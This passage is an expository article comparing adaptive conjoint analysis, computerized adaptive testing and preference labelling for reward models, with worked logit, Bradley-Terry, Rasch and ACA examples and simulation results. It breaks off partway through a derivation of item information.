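# What adaptive conjoint analysis and computerized adaptive testing teach about collecting preference data

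## The shared problem and the models behind it

In adaptive conjoint analysis and computerized adaptive testing, a computer chooses each new question based on the person's earlier answers. Market researchers use adaptive conjoint analysis to measure what people want from a product. Testing organisations use computerized adaptive testing to measure what people know or can do. Companies that train language models face a related problem. They pay people to say which of two chatbot answers is better, but they have far more pairs of answers than they can pay people to read.

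In all these cases most of the possible questions are a waste of time, though which ones differs from person to person. Johnson (2001), in *History of ACA*, gives the example of a laptop buyer who must choose between a 7-pound machine for $1,000 and a 3-pound machine for $2,000. With three prices and three weights there are nine possible laptops, and so 36 pairs to ask about. Eighteen of those pairs share a price or a weight. In nine more, one laptop is both cheaper and lighter, so anyone can guess the answer. The other nine are real trade-offs, and with luck, if the buyer makes no mistakes, the answers to two of them determine the other seven.

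A test-taker wastes time on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Weiss, 2011) gives the example of a hypothetical child and a bank of 210 questions sorted by difficulty. The examiner needs to ask only 60 of them, because the child would almost surely pass 50 of the others and fail the remaining 100.

To collect preference data, a company pays a labeller to read a prompt and two chatbot answers and record which answer is better. If one answer is gibberish, the company has paid for a judgement it could have predicted. Zhao and Jun (2026) point out in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that judgements cost more in fields such as medicine, where each may need an expert.

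Conjoint analysis is a survey method that uses a person's judgements of whole options to infer how much each feature matters. It estimates partworths. A partworth is the contribution of one feature level, such as a weight of 3 pounds, to a person's utility for an option. In computerized adaptive testing (CAT), a computer picks each item from an item bank, a stock of questions with estimated properties, based on the current estimate of the test-taker's ability. A preference label is a recorded judgement of which of two or more model responses is better.

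### Two traditions and a newcomer

Adaptive testing is older than the computer. In *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, Linacre (2000) recounts that in 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children harder or easier sets of questions depending on how they had done so far. The psychometrician Frederic Lord published a theory of "tailored testing" in 1970, which Chang (2013) cites among the field's early works in *Psychometrics Behind Computerized Adaptive Testing*. In the same decade, computers made it possible to adapt after every answer. Large programmes took much longer to introduce. The timeline in Sands, Waters and McBride (1996) puts early research for the US military's adaptive entrance test at about 1970 to 1977 and its operational introduction at about 1995 to 1997. Smarter Balanced, the organisation behind another adaptive test, reported in a notice titled *2015* that more than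 7 million American schoolchildren were taking its test by that year.

Conjoint analysis goes back to a 1964 paper on measurement by Duncan Luce and John Tukey, which Paul Green, a marketing professor, brought into marketing around 1970. Richard Johnson, then at the research firm Market Facts, independently developed much the same idea. A client had a product with 28 features and wanted to forecast demand for any version of it. Johnson's first solution, fielded in 1970, asked respondents to rank the cells of 42 tables, each crossing two features. Johnson writes that it was hard to stay attentive through the task, and many people took the shortcut of ranking row by row. He moved on to pairwise questions chosen by a computer, which his company, Sawtooth Software, released in 1985 as Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA).

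*A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2010) cites industry surveys by academics showing that ACA was the most widely used conjoint method of the 1990s. Sawtooth released its software for choice-based conjoint (CBC), in which people pick one option from each set shown, in 1993. CBC passed ACA in about 2000, according to a company survey of its users reported in *History of Sawtooth Software's CBC Program* (Johnson, 2011). Johnson and Orme both write as Sawtooth insiders, so they are well placed to describe what the software did but have a stake in how well it worked.

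Preference labels are newer than conjoint analysis and adaptive testing. Zhao and Jun trace the current way of training models on them to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and credit InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI, with making it popular.

### One formula under several names

Let $v_i$ be the utility that the laptop buyer gets from option $i$. Conjoint analysis usually takes this to be the sum of the partworths of the option's features, an assumption that Orme counts among the method's "heroic" ones. People do not choose the same way every time, so the model adds a random error to each utility and supposes that the buyer picks whichever option then has the highest total. If the errors are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the logit model, for which Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, sets out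 the assumptions. The probability of choosing $i$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{v_j}}$$

With only two options on offer this shrinks to

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_i} + e^{v_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i - v_j)}} = \sigma(v_i - v_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is shorthand for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo worked it out for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry found it again in 1952, according to the history in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Only the difference $v_i - v_j$ enters the formula. Add 100 to every utility and no prediction changes, so a utility of 5 means nothing by itself.

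Testing has its own version. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models giving the probability of an answer from a person's trait level and the item's properties. Write $\theta_n$ for the ability of person $n$ and $b_i$ for the difficulty of item $i$. The simplest IRT model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, is

$$P(n \text{ passes } i) = \sigma(\theta_n - b_i)$$

Difficulty is thus the ability at which a person has an even chance of passing. The two-parameter model, from Allan Birnbaum in 1968, adds a discrimination $a_i$, which governs how sharply the item separates people just below its difficulty from people just above:

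$$P(n \text{ passes } i) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_n - b_i)\big)$$

Notation varies across papers, which can confuse anyone comparing their numbers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, write the bracketed expression as $d_i + a_i\theta_n$, so that $b_i = -d_i/a_i$. Others, including *Analytics of Adaptive Online Testing in Practice Over a Decade* (2025), multiply the same expression by 1.7 to bring the logistic curve close to the normal one.

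Suppose the buyer's partworths are 1.5 for a price of 1,000 dollars, 0 for 2,000 dollars, 0.4 for a weight of 3 pounds and 0 for 7 pounds. The cheap, heavy laptop has utility 1.5 and the expensive, light one 0.4, a difference of 1.1. Since $e^{1.1}$ is about 3, the model gives odds of 3 to 1 that the buyer chooses the cheap one, or a 75 percent chance. Linacre uses the same figure for testing: a person whose ability is 1.1 units above an item's difficulty passes it 75 percent of the time. If the item has a discrimination of 2, the difference doubles to 2.2 and the chance of passing rises to 90 percent.

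The arithmetic agrees because the Rasch model has the same form as Bradley–Terry. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (2024) describes it as a Bradley–Terry tournament in which every match is between a person and an item. The equivalence also means that software built for tests can analyze paired comparisons. *Paired Comparisons with Standard Rasch Software* runs the results of a chess tournament through such a program and gets usable ratings after dividing the reported values by two.

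Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, drew a further consequence in 1978. Suppose a person passes exactly one of items 1 and 2. The chance of passing 1 and failing 2 is proportional to $e^{\theta - b_1}$, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to $e^{\theta - b_2}$. Divide the first by the sum of the two and $\theta$ drops out:

$$P(\text{passed 1} \mid \text{passed exactly one}) = \frac{e^{-b_1}}{e^{-b_1} + e^{-b_2}} = \sigma(b_2 - b_1)$$

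When a person compares two things directly, their general level drops out without any algebra. Andrich quotes the psychologist Louis Thurstone on a handwriting judge in a generous mood. Both specimens look better than usual to the judge, so the comparison between them is unaffected. This is a fair argument for asking labellers which answer is better instead of asking them to mark each one out of ten. But a particular liking for one of the two things does not cancel. Andrich sets that case aside because it is less likely with test items than with objects people have tastes about, which are the subject of preference surveys and chatbot labels.

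The logit model has a weakness of its own when there are three or more options, because it keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two options the same whatever else is on offer. *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) illustrates this with a famous example from the economist Daniel McFadden. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and a blue bus is added that is identical except for its color. The model then gives each option a probability of one third, although the car should sensibly stay at one half and the two buses should split the rest. Pairwise labels avoid the problem in its literal form because each comparison has only two possible answers.

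### The adaptive loop

An adaptive questionnaire follows the same steps whatever it measures. It starts from a prior estimate, presents a question, records the answer, updates the estimate, and then either stops or presents another question.

Each answer updates the estimate by the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose a test-taker's ability is either 0 or 2.2, with even odds between the two. The chance of passing an item of difficulty 1.1 is 25 percent at the lower ability and 75 percent at the higher. A pass therefore raises the odds on the higher ability to 3 to 1, and a second pass on a similar item raises them to 9 to 1. If the first item instead had a difficulty of −3, the chances of a pass would be 95 and 99 percent, and a correct answer would raise the probability of the higher ability only from 50 to 51 percent. The choice of questions can therefore matter more than their number,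 and researchers in both traditions have put much of their effort into rules for choosing the next one.

Real abilities are not limited to two values, so the prior is more than a convenience. After a single correct answer, the ability that best fits the data is infinite, because a correct answer becomes more likely as $\theta$ increases. The usual remedy, which Weiss describes, is to keep the estimate finite by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution until the person has answered at least one question correctly and one incorrectly. ACA gets its starting point from respondents, who first say which features matter to them and how much. The program turns this into rough partworths before the pairwise questions begin. It then revises them after each answer, and one respondent told Johnson that the experience was like playing chess against the computer.

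ACA respondents rate their preference on a scale from "strongly prefer left" to "strongly prefer right" instead of just choosing one option, because Johnson found that the strength of a preference carried extra information. The logit formula therefore describes CBC better than it describes ACA. ACA's later Bayesian software fits the graded answers by regression.

A sample record in Weiss shows the loop stabilizing. The program was set to stop when the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an estimate, fell to 0.20, or after 40 items.

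| Items answered | Ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.52 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 1.52 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 1.55 | 0.22 |

The early estimates vary a lot, partly because this program started with the hardest items in the bank to force a failure. By item 20, the estimate is within 0.03 of its final value. The next twenty items only reduce the standard error from 0.31 to 0.22, roughly as expected if uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The test reaches its item limit without meeting the target.

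A stopping rule can instead depend on the test's purpose. Linacre explains that a pass/fail test can end as soon as the estimate is clearly above or below the passing score. In *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Weiss and Şahin (2024) report many studies in which adaptive tests were at most half as long as fixed ones with no loss of precision. In one, adaptive testing cut a psychiatric questionnaire from more than 600 items to an average of 30, and from 115 minutes to 22, while its scores still correlated at 0.93 with those from the full version. However, Weiss has spent a career promoting the method, and a questionnaire that long leaves more room for cuts than a shorter one would.

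### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on preference labels to score responses. Given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it returns a number $r(x, y)$, which takes the place of utility in the Bradley–Terry formula: the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. With $y_k^{+}$ for the response that the labeller preferred in pair $k$ and $y_k^{-}$ for the other, it maximizes

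$$\sum_k \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^{+}) - r(x_k, y_k^{-})\big)$$

If the model scores one response 1.1 higher than the other and the labeller agrees, that pair adds log 0.75, or −0.29, to the total. If the labeller disagrees, it adds log 0.25, or −1.39, and training adjusts the scores to raise the total. Zhao and Jun study a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of numerical features. In practice the reward model is usually a language model altered to output one number. Developers use it to score responses written by the language model they are training, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct Preference Optimization, a 2023 alternative, needs labelled pairs just as much but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

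### What the shared formula hides

Preference surveys, unlike tests, have no answer key. When an able student misses an easy item, the key shows that the student made a mistake. When a buyer takes the heavy laptop against the model's prediction, the buyer may have slipped or the partworths may be wrong, and without a key we can't tell which. The distinction is slightly blurred because adaptive tests also measure attitudes and health, where Linacre notes that the developer simply declares which direction counts as "correct". Preference labels cover both kinds of comparison. One answer to a sum may be right and the other wrong, while two versions of a condolence letter differ in taste, but the label looks the same in both cases.

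The methods also differ in how many unknowns they must estimate. A typical adaptive test estimates one number per person, because each item's difficulty and discrimination have already been estimated from earlier test-takers' answers. This calibration requires many test-takers, and Weiss and Şahin doubt that CAT is feasible for a programme that must keep renewing its item bank with fewer than about 300. A conjoint survey has no such bank and many more unknowns. Johnson's first client, with 28 features of up to five levels each, could have needed as many as 112 partworths for every respondent. A reward model may have billions of adjustable weights, and a typical pair of responses goes to one labeller or a few, so nobody knows in advance how hard that pair is to judge.

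A test scores each person, and conjoint analysis usually tries to do the same. CBC could not at first, because each choice carried so little information that analysts pooled everyone's answers into one set of average partworths. That changed in the late 1990s with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates each person's partworths by combining their answers with the distribution of preferences across the whole sample. Pooled data had often seemed to show that the effect of price depended on the brand. Johnson reports that much of this dependence faded with individual estimates, because it had come from averaging over people with different preferences.

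Reward models usually still pool different people's judgements. In Zhao and Jun's set-up, one set of true weights generates every label. Suppose 100 labellers each judge the same pair once and 75 prefer the shorter answer. All of them might lean mildly towards brevity, each with the 1.1-unit difference of the laptop buyer, or 75 might always want the short answer and 25 never. The fitted score is the same in both cases, and single judgements from new labellers would not distinguish them, however many were collected, but asking the same people again would.

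Pooling is partly necessary because a reward model has to work on text that no labeller has seen. A conjoint model also predicts preferences for new products, but only for new combinations of features the researcher listed beforehand, such as an untried pairing of price and weight. Nobody can write such a list for chatbot answers, so the reward model has to learn from the labels both which properties of a text matter and how much. A few dozen labels from one person provide very little data for that.

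## How adaptive conjoint surveys choose the next question

Conjoint researchers had trouble getting enough answers from each person long before reward models existed. Sawtooth Software's *The ACA/Web v6.0 Technical Paper* (2007) gives the example of a product with a dozen features of four levels each. Once the researcher has fixed the scale, 35 partworths remain to be estimated, and a rule of thumb of three answers per unknown would require 105 questions. In 1977, about 1,300 young men answered a survey on military careers for the US Department of Defense at terminals connected to a central computer by telephone. Computer time and calls made long interviews expensive, so the researchers tried to get more out of each question, and ACA grew out of that effort.

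### ACA step by step

An ACA respondent first rates the levels of each feature, such as four computer brands. The program skips this step for features like price, where the order is obvious. It then asks how much the difference between the best and worst level of each feature matters. Sawtooth avoids asking "How important is price?" because the answer depends on the range of prices. If every airline ticket to a city costs either 100 or 101 dollars, price can't matter much.

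To get the starting partworths, the program centres each feature's level ratings on zero, scales them so that the best and worst are one unit apart, and multiplies them by an importance between 1 and 4. Suppose price has an importance of 4 for a laptop buyer and weight has an importance of 2. The starting partworths are then +2 for 1,000 dollars, −2 for 2,000 dollars, +1 for 3 pounds and −1 for 7 pounds.

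Next, the program builds the pairs. It picks the features that have appeared together least often, then the levels of those features that it has paired least often. It then uses the buyer's own partworths to choose how to combine those levels. With two levels of two features, there are two possible pairs. The program could show the cheap, light laptop against the expensive, heavy one, with utilities of 3 and −3, or the cheap, heavy one against the expensive, light one, with utilities of 1 and −1. It shows the second pair because those utilities are closer.

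The program records the buyer's graded answer as a number from −4 (left) to +4 (right). Write $u$ for the list of current partworths and $z$ for a description of the pair, with 1 for each level on the right, −1 for each level on the left and 0 for levels not on the screen. The predicted answer is $z^\top u$, the right-hand utility minus the left-hand one. If the actual answer is $r$, the least-squares update is

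$$u_{\text{new}} = u + \frac{r - z^\top u}{1 + z^\top C z}\, C z$$

The matrix $C$ records how uncertain the estimates are. It begins as the identity matrix, which treats every level as equally uncertain. With the cheap, heavy laptop on the left, the predicted answer is −2. Suppose the buyer answers −4. The surprise is −2 and the denominator is 5, so each of the four partworths moves by 0.4. The price partworths become +2.4 and −2.4, the weight partworths become +0.6 and −0.6, and the prediction for the same pair becomes −3.6. If the program repeated the pair, each partworth would move by only a ninth of the remaining surprise, because $C$ has shrunk in that direction.

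Sawtooth advises starting with pairs that differ on two features and moving up to three. It says that with more than three, respondents' confusion usually cancels the statistical gain. It recommends about three questions per partworth, including the ratings. Its final estimates combine the ratings with the pairs, and it says hierarchical Bayes usually gives better estimates than the least-squares method used during the interview.

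### Why ACA shows nearly equal pairs

Sawtooth's designers wanted a respondent's earlier answers to affect which pair came next. They borrowed the principle of utility balance from choice questions, where a choice is most informative when the respondent is about equally likely to pick either option. Under least squares, asking whichever question has the most uncertain answer would ignore those earlier answers, because the matrix $C$ depends on the pairs the program has shown and not on the responses to them. Two people with opposite tastes who had seen the same pairs would get the same next pair.

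Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA) uses nearly equal pairs partly because they keep respondents away from the ends of the scale and make the computer seem to be paying attention and asking more and more perceptive questions. But the borrowed principle of balancing pairs suits graded answers less well than choices, because a graded answer also shows how strong the preference is. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that ACA's balanced pairs bias the partworths and are often inefficient.

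Sawtooth's own review of the evidence is fairly favourable to ACA. It describes a 1993 study by Joel Huber and colleagues in which 400 shoppers judged refrigerators both in ACA and by rating whole products. ACA predicted 73 percent of their choices between pairs of refrigerators and the ratings predicted 68 percent, while shoppers repeated their own earlier choices 80 percent of the time. The ratings did worse than ACA only when they came first, predicting 64 percent of choices, compared with 74 percent when they followed ACA. The study doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, because ACA differs from whole-product ratings in many other ways, including its direct questions about features.

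### Cutting down the possibilities

*Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) presents a way to adapt CBC to each respondent, based on the geometry of choices. Each possible set of partworths is a point in space. If a buyer picks option A over option B and makes no mistakes, that choice rules out every point where B has the higher utility. The points that remain after each choice form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides.

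Suppose a buyer would pay up to $450 more for a laptop that weighs 3 pounds instead of 7, and up to $330 more for a long-lasting battery. The researcher knows only that the lower weight is worth between $0 and $800 to the buyer and the battery between $0 and $400. These dollar values are called partworths, and the possible pairs of them fill a rectangle. The program asks the buyer to choose between a laptop with one of these features at a higher price and a laptop without it, and each answer halves the remaining region.

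| Question | Choice | Value of low weight | Value of battery | Region left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0–800 | 0–400 | all |
| Light for 400 dollars more? | yes | 400–800 | 0–400 | 1/2 |
| Battery for 200 dollars more? | yes | 400–800 | 200–400 | 1/4 |
| Light for 600 dollars more? | no | 400–600 | 200–400 | 1/8 |
| Battery for 300 dollars more? | yes | 400–600 | 300–400 | 1/16 |
| Light for 500 dollars more? | no | 400–500 | 300–400 | 1/32 |

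Five answers have narrowed each value to a range of 100 dollars. Five questions about the battery alone would also have left 1/32 of the region, but the remaining part would be 800 dollars long and 12.50 dollars wide, and the researcher would have learned nothing about the value of weight. So each question should split the region evenly and cut across its longest axis, where the uncertainty is greatest.

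Real surveys have too many dimensions for anyone to see the longest axis, and computing it exactly would take too long between questions. The program instead finds a central point and fits an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around it. In the starting rectangle, the centre is at 400 and 200 dollars, and the longest axis meets the edges where weight is worth 0 and 800 dollars. These points represent two imaginary buyers, one who doesn't care about weight and one who cares a great deal. For each buyer, the program looks for the product they would like best among those whose features, using the values at the centre, add up to no more than a fixed budget. The two products therefore have about the same total value to someone at the centre, who would find them about equally attractive. The version that Toubia and colleagues tested shows four products at a time and uses the two longest axes.

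An even split of the region is called "choice balance", which is different from utility balance. Before the answer comes in, each product is about equally likely to be chosen, but only a buyer whose preferences lie near the centre of the region is torn between them. Someone who would pay 700 dollars for a light laptop finds the 400-dollar question easy, and the researcher learns just as much from the answer. In a survey of 354 prospective students of executive education, the method split the possibilities almost exactly as intended over 12 questions. The business school needed a single questionnaire design, so the survey could not show whether other questions would have worked better.

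### When an early answer is wrong

If the laptop buyer is distracted during the first question and turns down the light laptop at 400 dollars extra, the program puts the value of low weight between 0 and 400 dollars, which excludes the true value of 450. The buyer answers the next four questions correctly, taking the battery at 200 and 300 dollars and the light laptop at 200 and 300. The program then places the value of low weight between 300 and 400. More questions will move the estimate towards 400 but never past it. The buyer cannot correct the mistake, because the program only asks questions that split the remaining region, and none of those involve a premium above 400 dollars.

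Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, repaired this by leaving some weight on the excluded region. They suppose that the respondent picks the best of $J$ options with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. If each question splits the possibilities evenly, the belief after an answer is a mixture:

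$$\text{new belief} = \lambda \times (\text{old belief, cut down to fit the answer}) + (1-\lambda) \times (\text{old belief}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{Jp - 1}{J - 1}$$

With two options and $p = 0.8$, $\lambda$ is 0.6. The chosen half of the region gets 80 percent of the probability and the other half gets 20 percent. If $p = 1$, then $\lambda = 1$ and the method reduces to the original one.

After the buyer's mistake, there is still a 20 percent chance that low weight is worth more than 400 dollars to the buyer. Bayes' rule raises that chance to 29 percent when the buyer accepts the light laptop at 200 dollars extra, and to 42 percent when the buyer also accepts it at 300. If the program then returns to 400 dollars and the buyer accepts, the chance reaches 74 percent, so the estimate recovers from the mistake after a few more questions.

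The researcher has to choose $p$, and Toubia and colleagues set it from a pretest. In their simulations, accuracy barely changed over a wide range of values and fell only when $p$ implied almost random or almost perfect answers. Computing time is a bigger problem. Any earlier answer might have been wrong, so the number of regions in the mixture doubles with each question and reaches 65,536 after 16. Their program handled the regions with the most weight first and stopped after one second so that respondents would not notice a wait.

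### Measuring the uncertainty directly

Polyhedral methods represent uncertainty by the shape of a region. A fully Bayesian method instead keeps a probability distribution over all the partworths and updates it with the logit formula, which already allows for inconsistent choices. *Individually adapted sequential Bayesian conjoint-choice designs in the presence of consumer heterogeneity* (Yu, Goos and Vandebroek, 2011) proposed using this kind of method to choose each respondent's questions. For every candidate question, the program calculates how uncertain the partworths would be after each possible answer and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then asks the question with the lowest average uncertainty.

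The usual measure of that uncertainty is the D-error. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of $n$ partworths, the D-error is $\det(\Sigma)^{1/n}$, which gets smaller as the ellipsoid of plausible partworths shrinks. Calculating it exactly is slow. With 12 features that a product either has or lacks, there are 4,096 possible products and about 8.4 million pairs, and each pair requires integrals over 12 dimensions. Even in small surveys, respondents can wait seconds for the next question. Sauré and Vielma, in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, consider this approach impractical, though they were proposing a faster method.

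Their shortcut is to replace the exact distribution after each answer with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. The plausible partworths then always form an ellipsoid, and an update takes only one-dimensional integrals. They also prove that a question's expected effect on the D-error depends on just two numbers, the mean $m$ and the variance $s^2$ of the difference in utility between its two options. In a simplified version of their result, one answer multiplies the determinant of $\Sigma$ by

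$$\frac{1}{1 + s^2\, q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \sigma(m)$$

where $q$ is the predicted chance of choosing the first option at the mean partworths. The product $q(1-q)$ is largest at even odds, which favours choice balance. The variance $s^2$ is largest for a cut across the longest axis. Polyhedral selection pursues both aims by rule of thumb, whereas this formula gives the rate of exchange between them. A perfectly balanced question with $s^2 = 1$ multiplies the determinant by 0.80. A question with odds of 3 to 1 and $s^2 = 4$ multiplies it by 0.57, so here the lopsided question is the better one, because the researcher knows less about the trade-off it tests.

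Even with the formula, the program must search millions of pairs, so Sauré and Vielma use an optimization solver. On a 2012 desktop computer, the search took an average of 0.19 seconds per question when simulated answers were noisy and 0.29 seconds when they were accurate. These tests used 12 features and two options per question, and more options would require harder integrals.

In simulations, they compared the method with both polyhedral methods and with one by Bertsimas and O'Hair, which allows for a fixed share of wrong answers. When answers were noisy and tastes varied, 16 ellipsoidal questions led to correct predictions of 82 percent of new choices, compared with 77 percent for the probabilistic polyhedral questions and 76 percent for the original polyhedral ones. All three used the same Bayesian estimation. After four questions the figures were 71, 69 and 68 percent, so a short survey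 would have gained little from the ellipsoidal method.

These simulations favored the method because Sauré and Vielma drew the simulated buyers from the same distribution that the program assumed at the start. They also shifted the buyers' true average away from the assumed one. With hierarchical Bayes estimation, the probabilistic polyhedral questions then reached 83 percent after four questions, against 79 percent for the ellipsoidal ones, which led only by the sixteenth question, at 88 percent against 86. They left tests with real respondents to later work.

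### One design for everyone

A researcher can also improve the questions without adapting them to individuals. Huber and Zwerina in 1996, and Arora and Huber in 2001, developed a method now called aggregate customization. The researcher runs a pretest, estimates the average partworths, and then swaps feature levels between options in a standard design until the questions should be as informative as possible for the average buyer. Everyone gets the same questionnaire, so a mistaken answer can't lead to a worse next question. But a question whose options appeal about equally to the average buyer may be trivial for a buyer with unusual preferences.

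Other designs lie between a single fixed questionnaire and one that adapts during the interview. Sándor and Wedel, in *Differentiated Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs*, found in simulations that a small set of different questionnaires gave substantially more precise estimates than a single one. *Serial Choice Conjoint Analysis for Estimating Discrete Choice Models* (2010) proposes updating the questionnaire between respondents but not during an interview. These designs also require computation. Liu and Tang (2015), in *Construction of Heterogeneous Conjoint Choice Designs*, describe the computation needed to build even a few different questionnaires as a significant hurdle to their wider use. But the researcher can do most of this work while no respondent is waiting for the next question.

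In their 2004 simulations, Toubia and colleagues compared the original polyhedral method with customization over 16 questions. They estimated partworths with hierarchical Bayes and measured the typical error as a fraction of the average partworth's size. When simulated people answered accurately, the polyhedral method had errors of 0.57 for varied tastes and 0.42 for similar ones, compared with 0.61 and 0.77 for customization. When answers were noisy, the polyhedral method lost this advantage. Its error for varied tastes was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for customization. For similar tastes, both methods did worse than an orthogonal design, a standard fixed questionnaire that varies the features independently.

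The 2007 simulations by Toubia and colleagues tested whether allowing for mistakes would help, this time with only eight questions. Lower figures are better.

| Questions | Noisy answers, varied tastes | Noisy answers, similar tastes | Accurate answers, varied tastes | Accurate answers, similar tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.669 | 0.645 | 0.583 | 0.489 |
| Orthogonal | 0.644 | 0.604 | 0.562 | 0.450 |
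| Customized for the population | 0.610 | 0.597 | 0.514 | 0.404 |
| Original polyhedral | 0.599 | 0.630 | 0.497 | 0.441 |
| Polyhedral, allowing for mistakes | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.487 | 0.438 |
| Same, with prior knowledge of tastes | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.392 |

Allowing for mistakes lowered the polyhedral error in every column, but only by 1 to 3 percent. When tastes were similar, customized questions still did better. The adaptive method matched them only when the program also had prior knowledge of how tastes varied, and in the simulation that knowledge was roughly accurate. Part of the gain in the last row therefore comes from knowledge of the population, which customization also uses.

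When simulated respondents answered accurately and had similar tastes, customized questions did worse than random ones in the 2004 simulations but nearly matched the best method in the 2007 simulations. In 2007 the customized questions were based on the true population averages instead of pretest estimates, but the number of questions and the details of estimation had also changed, so the cause is hard to isolate. Anyone claiming that adaptive questions beat customized ones needs to say how good the pretest was.

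Toubia and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. American wineries wanted to know whether drinkers of good wine would accept screw caps. The survey described wines by closure, type, region, winery and price, with four levels of each. Every respondent answered two sets of ten questions, with a different method choosing the questions in each set. They later ranked six cases of wine, knowing that one in 200 respondents would win a case, although the law excluded Australians from the draw. The researchers scored each method by the correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual one.

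In Australia and New Zealand, the original polyhedral questions produced a correlation of 0.468, against 0.430 for an orthogonal design. The probabilistic version produced 0.483, against 0.449 for customized questions. In the United States, the probabilistic version had almost no advantage, at 0.300 against 0.293, and the customized questions did slightly better in the smaller of two American panels. Americans made up 1,203 of the 1,728 people in that comparison. Across all countries, neither adaptive method's lead was quite statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

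Every method predicted the Americans' rankings less well. Their answers may have been noisier, and the 2004 simulations had found that adaptation helps least when answers are noisy, but the panels came from different wine newsletters and may have differed in other ways. The experiment also provides little evidence about the repair, because none of the planned comparisons was between the probabilistic version and the original. A programming error gave about 200 Australians both versions. The probabilistic questions did better, but the group was too small for a significant result.

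The choice of questions could still matter to a winery. When the researchers used the American answers to predict market share if screw-cap wines sold at a 10-dollar discount, customized questions gave 44.3 percent and probabilistic polyhedral questions gave 39.8 percent. No sales figures showed which prediction was closer. The estimation method mattered at least as much as the questions. Averaged over all the panels and question designs, hierarchical Bayes reached a correlation of 0.411 and the best alternative reached 0.366. That gap was slightly larger than the one either adaptive method achieved over its rival in Australia and New Zealand.

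## How adaptive tests choose the next item

Choosing questions is easier in an adaptive test than in an adaptive conjoint survey, because the test estimates only one number and draws on a calibrated item bank. The basic rule is simply to ask the most informative question each time. Few large testing programmes follow this rule strictly, because everyone would soon be asked the same few questions.

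### The parts of an adaptive test

A CAT needs an item bank, a starting rule, a rule for picking the next item, a way to estimate ability and a stopping rule. The Defense Manpower Data Center's *CAT-ASVAB Technical Bulletin #1* (2006) describes all five in detail for the adaptive version of the ASVAB, the US military's entrance test. The government researchers who built the adaptive version wrote most of that description.

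Calibrating the bank traditionally takes hundreds of answers per item, according to *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company behind the Duolingo English Test. The ASVAB collects answers by placing one new, unscored item second, third or fourth in each adaptive subtest, so that test-takers won't recognise it and will try as hard on it as on the rest.

A bank also needs the right spread of difficulty. The ASVAB's planners asked for equal numbers of items at every level. In simulations, many of the very easy and very hard items were never used, while the arithmetic and vocabulary banks ran short of good items of medium difficulty, so the staff had to add more. *Feasibility of applying computerized adaptive testing* describes the opposite problem in a Korean medical examination, where the weakest and strongest students all answered the maximum of 50 items because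 the bank held too few that suited them.

The ASVAB starts everyone at average ability. In *Psychometric and psychological effects of review on computerized fixed and adaptive tests*, Olea, Revuelta and colleagues (2000) gave 184 students a Spanish test of English vocabulary that starts each person at a random point near the middle, so the first item varies. A program can also start from existing information about the person. The Duolingo test first asks people to tell real words from fake ones, then to complete words in a passage. The two skills correlate at 0.87, and in simulations, using both sets of answers to estimate each score reduced the typical error by 6 to 16 percent.

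The ASVAB stops after a fixed number of scored items, 15 in most adaptive subtests and 10 in the others. Its designers considered continuing until each score was precise enough, but people at the extremes would then have sat through long tests in which each extra item added very little. They also didn't want to explain to the public why some applicants got more questions than others. The NCLEX, the American nursing licensing exam, does vary its length. *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (Lim and Han, 2025) considers this well suited to pass/fail decisions. Such a test can end while the score is still imprecise. Weiss prints a record of one that stopped after 25 items, once the estimate (0.55) plus one standard error (0.43) dropped below the passing mark of 1.0.

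### How much one answer reveals

To choose an item, the program needs a measure of what the answer would reveal. Let $u$ be 1 if the person passes the item and 0 if not, and let $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$ be the chance of passing under the two-parameter model. The logarithm of the probability of the answer is

$$\ell(\theta) = u \log P + (1-u)\log(1-P)$$

If a small change in ability $\theta$ would make the answer much more or less likely, this function is steep, and the answer says a lot about $\theta$. The logistic curve has the convenient property that $dP/d\theta = aP(1-P)$, so the slope simplifies to

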